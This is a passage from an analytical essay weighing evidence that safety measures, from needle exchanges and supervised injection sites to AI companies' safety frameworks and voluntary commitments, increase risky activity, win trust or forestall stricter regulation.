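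Later research gives a fairly good answer on risk compensation. *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024) gathered 33 systematic reviews. One of these pooled 31 studies of needle exchanges, with more than 52,000 participants, and found a correlation of −0.024 between using an exchange and how often people injected. The margin of error ran from about −0.10 to +0.05, which allows only a weak link in either direction. Even this large sample doesn't settle the matter, because people who choose to visit an exchange may differ from those who don't, and the studies varied a lot. Tonin and colleagues rated most of the 33 reviews as low or critically low in quality. Their overview focused on people who inject drugs, so it has little evidence about people who had never injected.

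Summaries of this research have often gone further than the data. Drug Policy Facts' *Syringe Service Programs and HIV Prevention* quotes a review that described American data as "consistent with the conclusion that these programs do not encourage drug use" but warned that foreign studies had shown that unintended consequences can occur. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs* quotes a later statement that nearly 30 years of research has shown that exchanges "do not increase illegal drug use or crime". Data that are consistent with no effect can be just as consistent with a modest one. To show that there is no effect worth worrying about, a study has to be precise enough to rule out a modest one and include the people who might be affected.

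### More overdose deaths after exchanges opened

The economist Analisa Packham avoided the second problem by studying whole counties, where any new drug users would also be counted. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) used difference-in-differences, as the naloxone studies did, to compare 79 American counties where an exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. The table gives the results from comparing counties within the same state and year.

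| Outcome | Estimated change after an exchange opened | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnoses | −15% | −28% to −3% |
| All drug-related deaths | +12% | 0% to +23% |
| Opioid-related deaths | +22% | +3% to +40% |

This amounts to about one fewer HIV diagnosis and two or three more opioid deaths per county each year. If both estimates are right, the exchanges caused more deaths than they prevented, at least in the short run. Opioid deaths rose in all 105 versions of the analysis that Packham tried, and the rise was statistically significant in 76. Deaths from alcohol and traffic accidents did not change significantly. HIV diagnoses dropped mainly in urban counties, while opioid deaths rose most in rural ones.

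Packham suggested several ways in which an exchange could increase drug use. Free supplies make injecting cheaper. Clients feel less stigma, and they meet other users who may introduce them to new drugs. People may also expect the police to be lenient in a town that opens an exchange. Less stigma and an expectation of leniency could affect people who never visit the exchange, so these would be forms of normalization.

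However, Packham had no direct measure of drug use. Arrests for opioid possession rose by between 13% and 28%, but arrests also depend on policing. Opioid-related emergency visits rose too, but those data covered whole states, and Packham acknowledged that exchanges may teach people to call for help. The data also don't separate new users from existing ones, so even if exchanges did cause the extra deaths, all of them might have been among people who already injected.

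Fentanyl is the main reason to doubt that the exchanges increased deaths. The rise in deaths came mostly from the 55 counties where exchanges opened in 2013 or later, just as fentanyl was spreading. Fentanyl reached different places at different times, as Stacey McKenna pointed out in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, a review of the paper for R Street, which supports harm reduction. Local health workers may have opened exchanges because they saw fentanyl coming, which would distort the estimates. Legislators may have passed naloxone laws for the same reason, with the same effect.

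Packham's comparison within states accounts for anything that hit a whole state at once, and comparing each county with its neighbours gave a similar result. But neither method accounts for fentanyl if it reached one county before the next. In an *FAQ* about the study, Packham acknowledges that counties may open exchanges because the opioid crisis has hit them hard, but says deaths had followed similar paths before the openings. This is less reassuring than it would usually be, because in many of these counties the earlier years came before fentanyl was common and so show little about how deaths would have moved once it arrived.

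Some of the other criticisms are weaker. IDPC's *Needle and syringe programmes save lives* argues, as does McKenna, that exchanges survive where injecting is increasing, so a list of surviving exchanges will be a list of places with more overdoses. But Packham found only two closures, which is too few to matter much unless the records missed many more. McKenna added that some exchanges had probably operated unofficially before their recorded opening dates. That would more likely hide an effect than create one, because the "before" years would already include some of it.

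Many exchanges of the period also had no programme to teach people to respond to overdoses and give them naloxone. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 survey in which only 55% of American exchanges had one. This could explain why the exchanges failed to reduce deaths, but not why deaths went up. Packham's result is a good reason to stop saying that research has proved exchanges harmless, but it is not evidence that they normalized drug use.

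### Who started injecting in Vancouver?

Insite, the first legal supervised injection site in North America, opened in Vancouver in September 2003. Kerr, Tyndall and colleagues (2007) interviewed 1,065 randomly recruited clients for *Circumstances of First Injection Among Illicit Drug Users*, looking for new injectors. The clients had been injecting for a median of 15.9 years, calculated from their current age and age at first injection. One man had injected for the first time at Insite, and 14 other people had started elsewhere since it opened.

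Kerr and colleagues scaled these figures up to Insite's roughly 5,000 clients, which gave about 5 first injections on the premises and 70 elsewhere. For comparison, they estimated that about 100 of Vancouver's 1,250 street youths would start injecting in a single year. They concluded that any rise in people starting to inject was unlikely to have offset the site's benefits.

The study does show that hardly anyone started injecting inside Insite, but this is unsurprising because Insite did not admit first-time injectors and made new visitors sign a form stating that they had injected before. The study can't show how many people started because Insite existed. Nobody in the sample was under 19, so a 17-year-old who came to see injecting as acceptable and tried it in a friend's room would not have been interviewed. That person would not have affected the benchmark of 100 either, because Kerr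 and colleagues took the rate from earlier research on Canadian street youths and did not measure it in Vancouver after the site opened.

A better study would have counted new injectors across the city before and after the opening, but even a perfect count might have been too small to detect a modest increase. If 100 people start injecting in an average year, chance alone can easily make the number 85 or 115. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase, researchers would need to count roughly 1,600 new injectors before the opening and 1,800 after it, which would take about 16 years on each side at 100 a year. A 50% increase would show up within a year or two.

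A separate study, *Impact of a medically supervised safer injection facility on community drug use* by Kerr, Stoltz and colleagues, measured how often people relapsed into injecting or stopped. It used interviews with 871 people recruited from the wider community, so it could have picked up effects on people who never visited Insite. According to BC Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS's *Supervised injection site not discouraging those wishing to stop injecting*, a relapse meant that someone who had reported not injecting later reported injecting, and stopping meant the reverse. Neither rate changed substantially after Insite opened. Fewer people started bingeing on drugs, which the researchers, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Benefits of a Supervised Consumption Facility*, took as a sign that there had been no risk compensation.

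This is useful evidence against a large effect on current and former injectors. But the study had no comparison city, so anything else that changed in Vancouver over those years could have hidden an increase or produced the fall in bingeing. It also excluded people who had never injected. Crime figures have the same weakness. Wood, Tyndall and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of a medically supervised safer injecting facility on drug dealing*, counted 124 drug-trafficking incidents in the neighbourhood in the year before Insite opened and 116 in the year after. That makes a surge in dealing unlikely, but dealing is only loosely related to how many people take up drugs.

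Supporters nonetheless treated the question as settled. Drucker (2006) wrote in *Insite*, an editorial against closing the site, that studies "convincingly demonstrate" that it does not increase drug use. The studies supported only the narrower claim that existing injectors had not relapsed or kept injecting at substantially higher rates.

*Self-reported changes in drug use behaviors and syringe disposal methods* (Kinnard, Howe and colleagues, 2014) was an even smaller study, surveying 41 people at a supervised site in Copenhagen. A finding that half the clients had changed a habit would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The survey could therefore detect only very large changes in clients' behaviour, and it could not show any effect on onlookers.

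### Two centres in New York

The first two officially approved supervised consumption sites in the United States opened in New York in November 2021. By February 2023, more than 2,300 people had used them, and staff had intervened in over 700 overdoses without a death. *Overdose Prevention Centers, Crime, and Disorder in New York City* (Chalfin, del Pozo and Mitre-Becerril, 2023) compared the streets around the two sites with those around 17 needle exchanges that had no supervised rooms. The data covered almost three years before the opening and 13 months after it.

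| Outcome in the immediate vicinity | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | −7.8% | −25.8% to +14.5% |
| Property crime | +2.1% | −17.0% to +25.6% |
| Emergency calls for medical help | −45.9% | −75.2% to +18.1% |
| Non-emergency calls about drugs | +101.9% | −31.0% to +491.1% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, including the doubling of calls about drugs. Before the centres opened, the few blocks around each one had only about one such call every two months, so a handful of extra calls could double the figure. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of almost a third to a sixfold rise. Chalfin and colleagues describe the estimate as imprecise, and it would be wrong to report it as "no increase". The crime estimates are more precise and make a very large increase unlikely.

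The study measured crime, policing and complaints, so it also didn't test whether the centres increased drug use. Both the comparison areas and the two centres' neighbourhoods already had needle exchanges. If an exchange by itself makes drug use seem normal, the comparison wouldn't detect that effect.

### Deaths across whole populations

If supervised consumption sites greatly increased drug use, overdose deaths in the surrounding population should eventually rise. In *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025) found six studies since 2016 of how the sites affect these deaths, all from Canada. The two with proper comparison groups covered British Columbia and Ontario, and neither found a significant province-wide effect. In Ontario, overdose deaths were lower than expected in the areas around London and Thunder Bay.

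In Toronto, deaths within 500 metres of a site fell by 67%, while the 24% fall farther away was not statistically significant. The review rated the Toronto study at high risk of bias, mainly because it did too little to account for other differences. In a correction, Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) added that the Toronto researchers had also adjusted for differences between neighbourhoods in another analysis and again found fewer deaths closer to the sites. An earlier overview, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, rated the evidence on supervised sites as low or very low certainty.

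A null result for a whole province is hard to interpret because the sites are so small. In Ontario, they cover less than 1% of the occasions when people risk an overdose. Even if they prevented every death on those occasions, total deaths would fall by less than 1%, too little for any study of this kind to distinguish from chance.

Only clients benefit from the supervision, but normalization could also affect people who never visit the site, since anyone who reads a newspaper can learn that the government has opened a place to inject drugs. By the break-even formula, a site that removes 1% of the harm loses its whole benefit if drug use in the province grows by about 1%. The Canadian studies could not have detected an increase that small either. They give some reassurance that the sites did not cause a disaster, but they cannot show whether such small effects add up to a gain or a loss.

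AI safety standards have the same asymmetry. A framework that barely changes how a company builds its models could still reassure many people.

### What do onlookers think?

A more direct approach is to ask young people whether needle exchanges encourage drug use. In the winter of 1998–99, researchers asked 1,110 ninth and tenth graders at four high schools in Baltimore, where the needle exchange was well established, how various things affect teenagers' decisions about illegal drugs. About 11% thought that seeing drug users go to the exchange encouraged drug use, compared with 50% for friends' drug use and 44% for parents' drug use.

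Even the 11% may be too high, because some teenagers apparently give that answer about almost anything. Between 6% and 7% of the students thought that drug education at school encouraged drug use, and about 6% thought the same of anti-drug advertisements on television. Another 42% thought that seeing people go to the exchange made no difference. Students who knew more about the exchange were less likely to think it encouraged drug use.

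The survey is evidence against the idea that teenagers commonly take an exchange as permission. However, it recorded their opinions about what influences teenagers, and people are often wrong about that. It also included no comparison city without an exchange. Researchers could get better evidence by telling a random half of a group of teenagers that their town was opening an exchange, then asking the whole group how dangerous and how acceptable they thought heroin was. That would isolate the message's effect on their attitudes, though not on their behavior years later.

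Personal contact seems to matter a great deal in first injections. Three-quarters of the Insite clients in Kerr and colleagues' survey said that somebody else had injected them the first time. Among 26 young drug users interviewed in Vancouver, another user had often helped with the first injection. Official policy probably has less influence than a friend who injects, but it could still have some, for instance by making that friend less reluctant to help a beginner.

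### The same question about e-cigarettes

Tobacco researchers have far more data on new users. Many studies have followed teenagers over time and found that those who try e-cigarettes are more likely to smoke later. If vaping leads them to smoke, e-cigarettes could increase smoking among people who would otherwise have avoided it, even though they are safer for existing smokers.

The correlation is hard to interpret because the teenagers who try vaping are not a random group. Suppose there are 1,000 teenagers, of whom 200 are strongly drawn to risk. Half of the risk-takers vape, compared with 5% of the other 800. Suppose also that 30% of the risk-takers and 3% of the others will later smoke, whether or not they vape. Then 22% of the vapers go on to smoke, compared with 6% of the non-vapers. Vapers are more than three times as likely to become smokers, even though vaping has no effect on later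 smoking in this example.

Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as whether a teenager's friends smoke, but unmeasured traits usually account for some of the difference. National trends are a useful check. Smoking among American teenagers continued to fall during the 2010s while vaping spread rapidly, which is hard to reconcile with vaping causing a large increase in smoking. But smoking might have fallen faster without e-cigarettes, so the trend doesn't rule out a smaller increase.

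Even a clear answer on whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke would only partly settle the question about normalization. A teenager who vapes may move on to cigarettes because of nicotine addiction, rather than because safer products have made nicotine seem respectable. The studies of individual teenagers mostly compare those who vape with those who do not, so they could miss a change in norms that affects both groups.

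### Politicians and the police

Political resistance to needle exchanges in the United States has persisted as they have spread, which suggests that they have not made drug use seem acceptable to the public. Des Jarlais reports that the health secretary declared exchanges safe and effective in 1998, but the Clinton administration kept the ban on federal funding because it expected Congress to overrule any change. Congress lifted the ban in 2009, restored it two years later, and relaxed it after a 2015 outbreak in which 181 people caught HIV in an Indiana county of fewer than 24,000. Even then, federal money could pay for staff and rent but not needles. The R Street Institute (2025) describes a growing backlash, with several states and local communities moving to repeal or restrict exchanges.

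Supervised sites have met similar opposition. After the New York centres opened, Pennsylvania lawmakers passed a measure that effectively banned such sites, and Manhattan's federal prosecutor threatened to close the two New York centres. This opposition suggests that making an activity safer doesn't reliably calm its opponents. Such programs may still normalize drug use among teenagers or potential users, since a policy can anger some people while reassuring others.

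The New York police, however, became much more tolerant. Relative to the comparison areas, drug arrests immediately around the two centres fell by 83% and criminal summonses by 88%. The city had promised that clients could visit without police interference, so the drop was a deliberate part of the policy rather than a side effect of the message it sent. It is still the clearest example in this research of a safety measure weakening enforcement of the law against the activity it makes safer.

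Safety measures may reassure people more easily in AI than in drug policy. People who inject drugs are a stigmatized group with little political influence, and most voters don't want more injecting. AI companies present their safety frameworks to investors and legislators, many of whom already want development to continue. The backlash against needle exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how these investors and legislators will respond.

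## Do safety commitments win AI companies trust, staff and money?

Many investors and legislators favour AI development, but that doesn't show that safety frameworks persuaded them. People who already want development to continue may welcome a framework even if they would have supported development without it. A proper test would compare companies that adopt a safety standard with similar companies that don't. Economists have made such comparisons for a standard unrelated to AI.

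### Firms that earned a quality certificate

ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality. A firm writes down its procedures and keeps records of following them, and an outside auditor then certifies the firm. The auditor checks the procedures, not the products, so a firm that follows its procedures could in principle be certified even if its products are poor.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared firms that adopted the standard with matched firms that did not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

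These results suggest that a certificate brings a firm customers and allows it to hire. However, matching makes firms alike only in ways researchers can observe. An owner who expects orders to double may seek a certificate to help organize a growing workforce, in which case the growth led to the certificate. A firm close to bankruptcy is unlikely to start months of paperwork, so adopters would survive more often even if the certificate did nothing.

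Gavin Dick, of Kent Business School, reviewed the research and considered four possible explanations for certified firms' better results. Dick thought lower waste was the only benefit one could safely attribute to certification. Javorcik and Sawada attribute more to certification, finding that it increased sales, exports and employment. Profits, productivity and wages rose later, though the results for productivity and wages were less robust. Certification therefore seems likely to bring some commercial benefit, but part of it may come from better management rather than legitimacy.

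Even proof that adopters benefit would not show that their industry had grown. If two firms have 100 customers each, and one earns a certificate and takes ten customers from the other, it ends up with 22% more customers than its rival, but the two firms still have 200 in total. A safety framework could likewise draw customers and engineers from a careless AI company to a careful one without speeding up the industry.

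### What the public believes

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and usually judge their own compliance, so outsiders have less reason to trust a framework than an ISO certificate. Surveys suggest that outsiders notice the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites recent polling which found that Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by the government. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australians repeatedly asked for a doctor to check what an AI system produces and for somebody to be clearly responsible for errors, neither of which a frontier safety framework provides.

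Trust in AI companies is low. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of AI experts, who are more likely to have read the companies' promises. By then most of the leading American developers had signed the White House commitments and published a safety framework, so these documents had not produced widespread trust.

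Public confidence in AI companies might have been even lower without safety commitments, but most people have probably never heard of a frontier safety framework. The Pew and Australian surveys did not test whether a framework raises trust, for example by showing one to a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves' answers. People may also use a product they say they distrust, so survey answers about trust are only a rough guide to what they will buy.

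### Recruits and the promise to pause

The evidence that a framework helped a company recruit is better. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, people who had taken the commitment seriously asked what the company had gained from it. In April 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gathered their complaints and Anthropic employees' replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

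Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He argued that senior staff had benefited hugely because the policy gave them "social license" to work there. Many of their acquaintances considered frontier AI extremely dangerous, and the promise to stop under stated conditions gave staff an answer to the obvious objection to helping build it. This is the kind of legitimacy critics fear, although it came from a small community rather than the wider public.

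Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, charged more specifically that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it plausible that the commitments had helped attract safety-conscious investors, but could not confirm it.

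Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, responded to these charges. Thomas wrote that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Thomas expected that some colleagues had used the commitments to dismiss critics. On regulation, Thomas said the aim had been to get such commitments into law. Thomas declined to discuss fundraising, except to point out that the Series A, an early investment round, took place well before the policy existed.

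The admission about recruitment is stronger evidence than the accusation, because an Anthropic employee had little reason to invent it. But it doesn't show how large the effect was. Neither side counted the engineers who would have gone elsewhere without the policy, and Anthropic might have hired others in their place.

The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone had been misleading. Evan Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the change, Hubinger explained that the policy had stated clearly where the lines were, but not that the company would never move them. The original remark had sounded to Mowshowitz like an attack on anyone who questioned how strong the commitments were. Thomas thought that critics had taken it out of context. But Thomas conceded that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024,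 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be, and called this poor judgement.

A promise can attract recruits without anybody lying. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, so he probably believed in them. An employee who believes in a promise is also likely to be more persuasive than one who doubts it. The policy's text had always allowed for revision, but a recruit who heard about the policy from a trusted friend may not have asked about that clause.

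### Customers and investors

It is easier to claim that safety has commercial value than to show it. For example, inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* says that Anthropic has become the default choice for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare. It attributes this to the company's legal status as a public benefit corporation, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board, and its published safety research. The article gives no data to support this explanation, and it lists Claude's coding ability as a selling point before it mentions any of these three factors.

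A hospital or bank may well check a supplier's governance before buying, but it mostly needs a system that is reliable and keeps its records private. It learns little about either from a framework for preventing the spread of biological weapons. To find out whether frameworks help companies win contracts, a researcher would need to know why buyers chose one supplier over another.

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and described its business to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. It also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*,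 the risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers doesn't show what investors care about. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, the company presented its commitments to investors rather differently from how its employees had presented them to worried engineers. A promise that could stop the company may attract recruits but put off investors.

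Investors did not abandon Anthropic after it withdrew the promise to pause. By the time of the filing, it had raised $141 billion in total, according to Mowshowitz. But a small loss of confidence would be hard to detect, because the company's revenue was growing quickly and its public dispute with the Pentagon had won it some admirers.

Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand in October, so a shortage of cash was not holding it back. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can't pay for without a great deal of future revenue or new investment. Investors' confidence will therefore probably matter more to its speed in later years than it did in 2026.

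### How much the documents promise

Safetywashing is partly a matter of motive, which is hard to prove. But researchers can measure whether people believe a company has promised more than its document contains, as many did with Anthropic's pause, and whether the company does less than the document requires.

Stelling and colleagues scored the content of each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they divided among four equally weighted parts of risk management. A firm commitment earned a higher mark than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers gave the first marks, and two others checked them for consistency across companies.

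| Part of risk management | Best company | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The typical company falls furthest short of the best available practice in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can improve governance without a scientific breakthrough, as other industries have for decades. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

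These marks don't measure how much risk a company has removed, since a company can earn them for describing a process that works badly. The criteria also come from industries that had far longer to develop their rules. The evaluators had a possible conflict of interest because they work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% for its safety practices in general, so an outsider's impression of the company could depend heavily on which score they used.

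Stelling and colleagues hope that ratings will encourage companies to improve. They cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This is indirect evidence that companies expect to benefit from a reputation for safety. But Stelling and colleagues also warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly to improve their reputation.

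### Whether companies do what they promised

Some companies have plainly not done what they promised. Six that had promised a framework after the Seoul summit, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. xAI committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where developers normally report them. In July 2025, Grok 4 also exceeded the specific capability thresholds for cyberattacks in a draft of xAI's framework. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds.

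The most systematic check on conduct covers the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. It scores 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

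The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights is only 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The higher figure must be a mistake, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be more than about 21%.

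The scores may understate what companies do, because a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The scores can also overstate it. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that produced neither got full marks automatically. The average among the other eight was 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

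All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they were sharing non-public information with the government. Companies seem more willing to keep a promise when it suits their business, but this can't be the whole explanation. Most would probably benefit from paying outsiders to report flaws in their systems, yet half scored zero on that commitment.

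A company can also score well without having changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Similarly, well-run firms may be the ones that seek ISO 9001 certificates. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first two places in both evaluations and have also raised very large sums. This doesn't show that safety brought them the money, because money also pays for safety staff and long reports.

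### When people believe a hollow promise

A standard that does little is fairly harmless if everybody knows it does little, but it becomes dangerous when people believe in it and change their behaviour as a result. The break-even calculation shows this. Suppose a strong standard cuts the harm per unit of activity by 50% and a hollow one cuts it by 5%. Suppose also that activity grows by 20% if people believe the standard is strong, and doesn't grow otherwise.

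| | People believe it is strong | People do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong standard | Total harm falls by 40% | Total harm falls by 50% |
| Hollow standard | Total harm rises by 14% | Total harm falls by 5% |

Only the hollow standard that people believe in leaves everyone worse off. The 20% growth figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for AI, but growth of little more than 5% would produce the same result. The calculation also leaves out the possible benefits of belief. If a strong standard draws customers away from careless companies to a careful one, believing in it could reduce harm further. Belief in a hollow standard would reward a company that had only written a better document.

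"Legitimacy" can mean that outsiders approve of something or that it deserves their approval. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the word in the second sense, for decisions that an institution can justify with reasons that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. If people believe a hollow standard, it is legitimate only in the first sense.

The Pew figures suggest that the general public is not especially credulous. But to grow faster, a company needs the trust of only a few thousand skilled recruits and a much smaller number of large investors. Some of the recruits who believed in Anthropic's pause knew the subject well and had heard about the policy from people who worked there, so expertise was not much protection against misplaced trust.

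Independent audits could narrow the gap by giving outsiders better evidence than a company's word, but errors in those audits would also do more harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court, for instance by suggesting that a user was to blame. That would be a fair reward for good conduct if the auditor had been careful, but otherwise the company would have gained both trust and legal protection from a standard that had made its models little safer.

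## Do voluntary codes keep stricter laws away?

Critics fear that voters and politicians who see AI companies restraining themselves will stop asking for a law that binds everyone. This is probably the most serious harm they attribute to safety standards, more serious than helping one company win customers or investors, because only governments can set limits for a whole industry. Karnofsky considered this harm unlikely, and Christiano expected company frameworks to help regulators. Researchers had already tested whether promises to protect the environment reduce demand for laws.

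### Promises to protect the environment

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz surveyed three groups that often demand environmental rules: activists, government officials and ordinary voters. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. The voters were 1,708 adults whose answers the researchers weighted to match the American population. The officials were 923 people sampled in 2015 and 608 sampled in 2016.

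Each person first read arguments for and against a strict law and said whether the government should pass it. One such law would ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink. The researchers then asked whether the government should still pass the ban if all food and drink manufacturers had voluntarily agreed to use containers with at least 70% recycled content. For some people, chosen at random, the figure was 30%. Everyone in the main experiments also considered a version in which only half of the manufacturers took part. Other questions dealt with bluefin tuna, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides and wind turbines.

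The table shows how much support for the law changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. People answered questions about three issues, and the ranges show how the effect varied between their first, second and third issues.

| Group | All firms make a demanding promise | All firms make a modest promise | Half make a demanding promise | Half make a modest promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
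| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Support for the law fell more among activists than among officials. Both groups responded somewhat more to demanding promises than to modest ones, but the number of companies that had joined mattered much more to them. Voters also responded more when all companies took part, but Malhotra and colleagues found that voters did not distinguish between demanding and modest promises.

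The second sample of officials considered a wider range of participation. When half of the companies joined, the share of officials who supported the law fell by 2 percentage points, and at 55% participation it rose by 1. It fell by 3 points at 75%, 6 at 95%, and 11 when every company joined. The last 5% of companies therefore made almost as much difference as the other 95%. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz reported that voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation "only when nearly all companies" took part. In the published version, they describe the effect as strongest when all companies take part, which better fits the smaller drops at 75% and 95%.

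Malhotra (2019) also simulated political contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters won 68% of the time when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies made a modest promise, and 4% when all made a demanding one. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". A shift of 10 or 20 points in opinion can change the result this often only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Real legislation also depends on lobbyists, committee chairs and party leaders, who may not follow opinion closely.

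It was partly reasonable for voters in these experiments to lose interest in a ban. If every fishing company stays out of 40% of the waters where bluefin tuna live, a ban on selling the fish would save fewer of them than before and put more people out of work for each fish saved. It is harder to defend the voters who gave a modest promise as much credit as a demanding one.

People who are asked the same question twice, with good news in between, might also think they are expected to change their answer. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in 2018 with about 4,000 more people, some of whom gave their opinion only once, after reading about a promise. The effects were about the same size. The samples of officials are a bigger weakness. Only about 9% of the officials invited in 2015 and 6% of those invited in 2016 completed the survey, and more than three-quarters of those who did worked in local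 government. The promises were also hypothetical, so respondents had no record of broken promises to consider.

Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on AI. If people react to AI promises as they did to environmental ones, a single company's framework should hardly reduce demand for a law, but a code signed by the whole industry could reduce it a great deal. Such a code may therefore be a greater danger than Anthropic's framework, which critics focused on in 2023. A code can attract more companies by requiring less of each, and the environmental results suggest that the extra signatures would reassure people more than the weaker terms would worry them.

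### When the law copies the promise

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) seems to contradict this. Dana and Nadler ran two studies of how corporate practices affect public support for legislation, and gave sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs as examples of such practices. People who hear that companies have changed their ways might think the problem is being handled, or they might notice a problem they had never considered and decide that the government should regulate it. Dana and Nadler found that a company's announcement could increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

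The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had already adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further, such as a ban on plastic containers after companies had promised to recycle more. Someone who hears that a supermarket has stopped selling eggs from caged hens may well think that every supermarket should have to do the same, and that nobody needs to go further.

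For AI, this suggests that both sides of the 2023 dispute could be right. Company frameworks may make it easier to pass a law requiring frameworks, as Hubinger and Christiano hoped, but harder to pass one limiting what companies can build, the kind of law Miotti and Leahy wanted.

Companies have their own reasons to support a milder law. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some firms adopt costly measures partly to bring about tougher regulation, which raises their rivals' costs. An AI company that already pays for extensive safety testing would benefit if its competitors had to pay for it too. It would gain much less from a law that also restricted its own plans.

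Even if a strict law comes eventually, a voluntary code may postpone it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad modelled how activists, regulators and companies respond to each other. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay might be acceptable if it led to a cheaper solution to plastic waste. In Gan's racing scenario, however, a delay that long would exceed the whole dangerous period of AI development, which lasts only 18 months.

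### A promise without penalties

The chemical industry has a much longer record of self-regulation. In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of new laws. In the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that every member had to accept.

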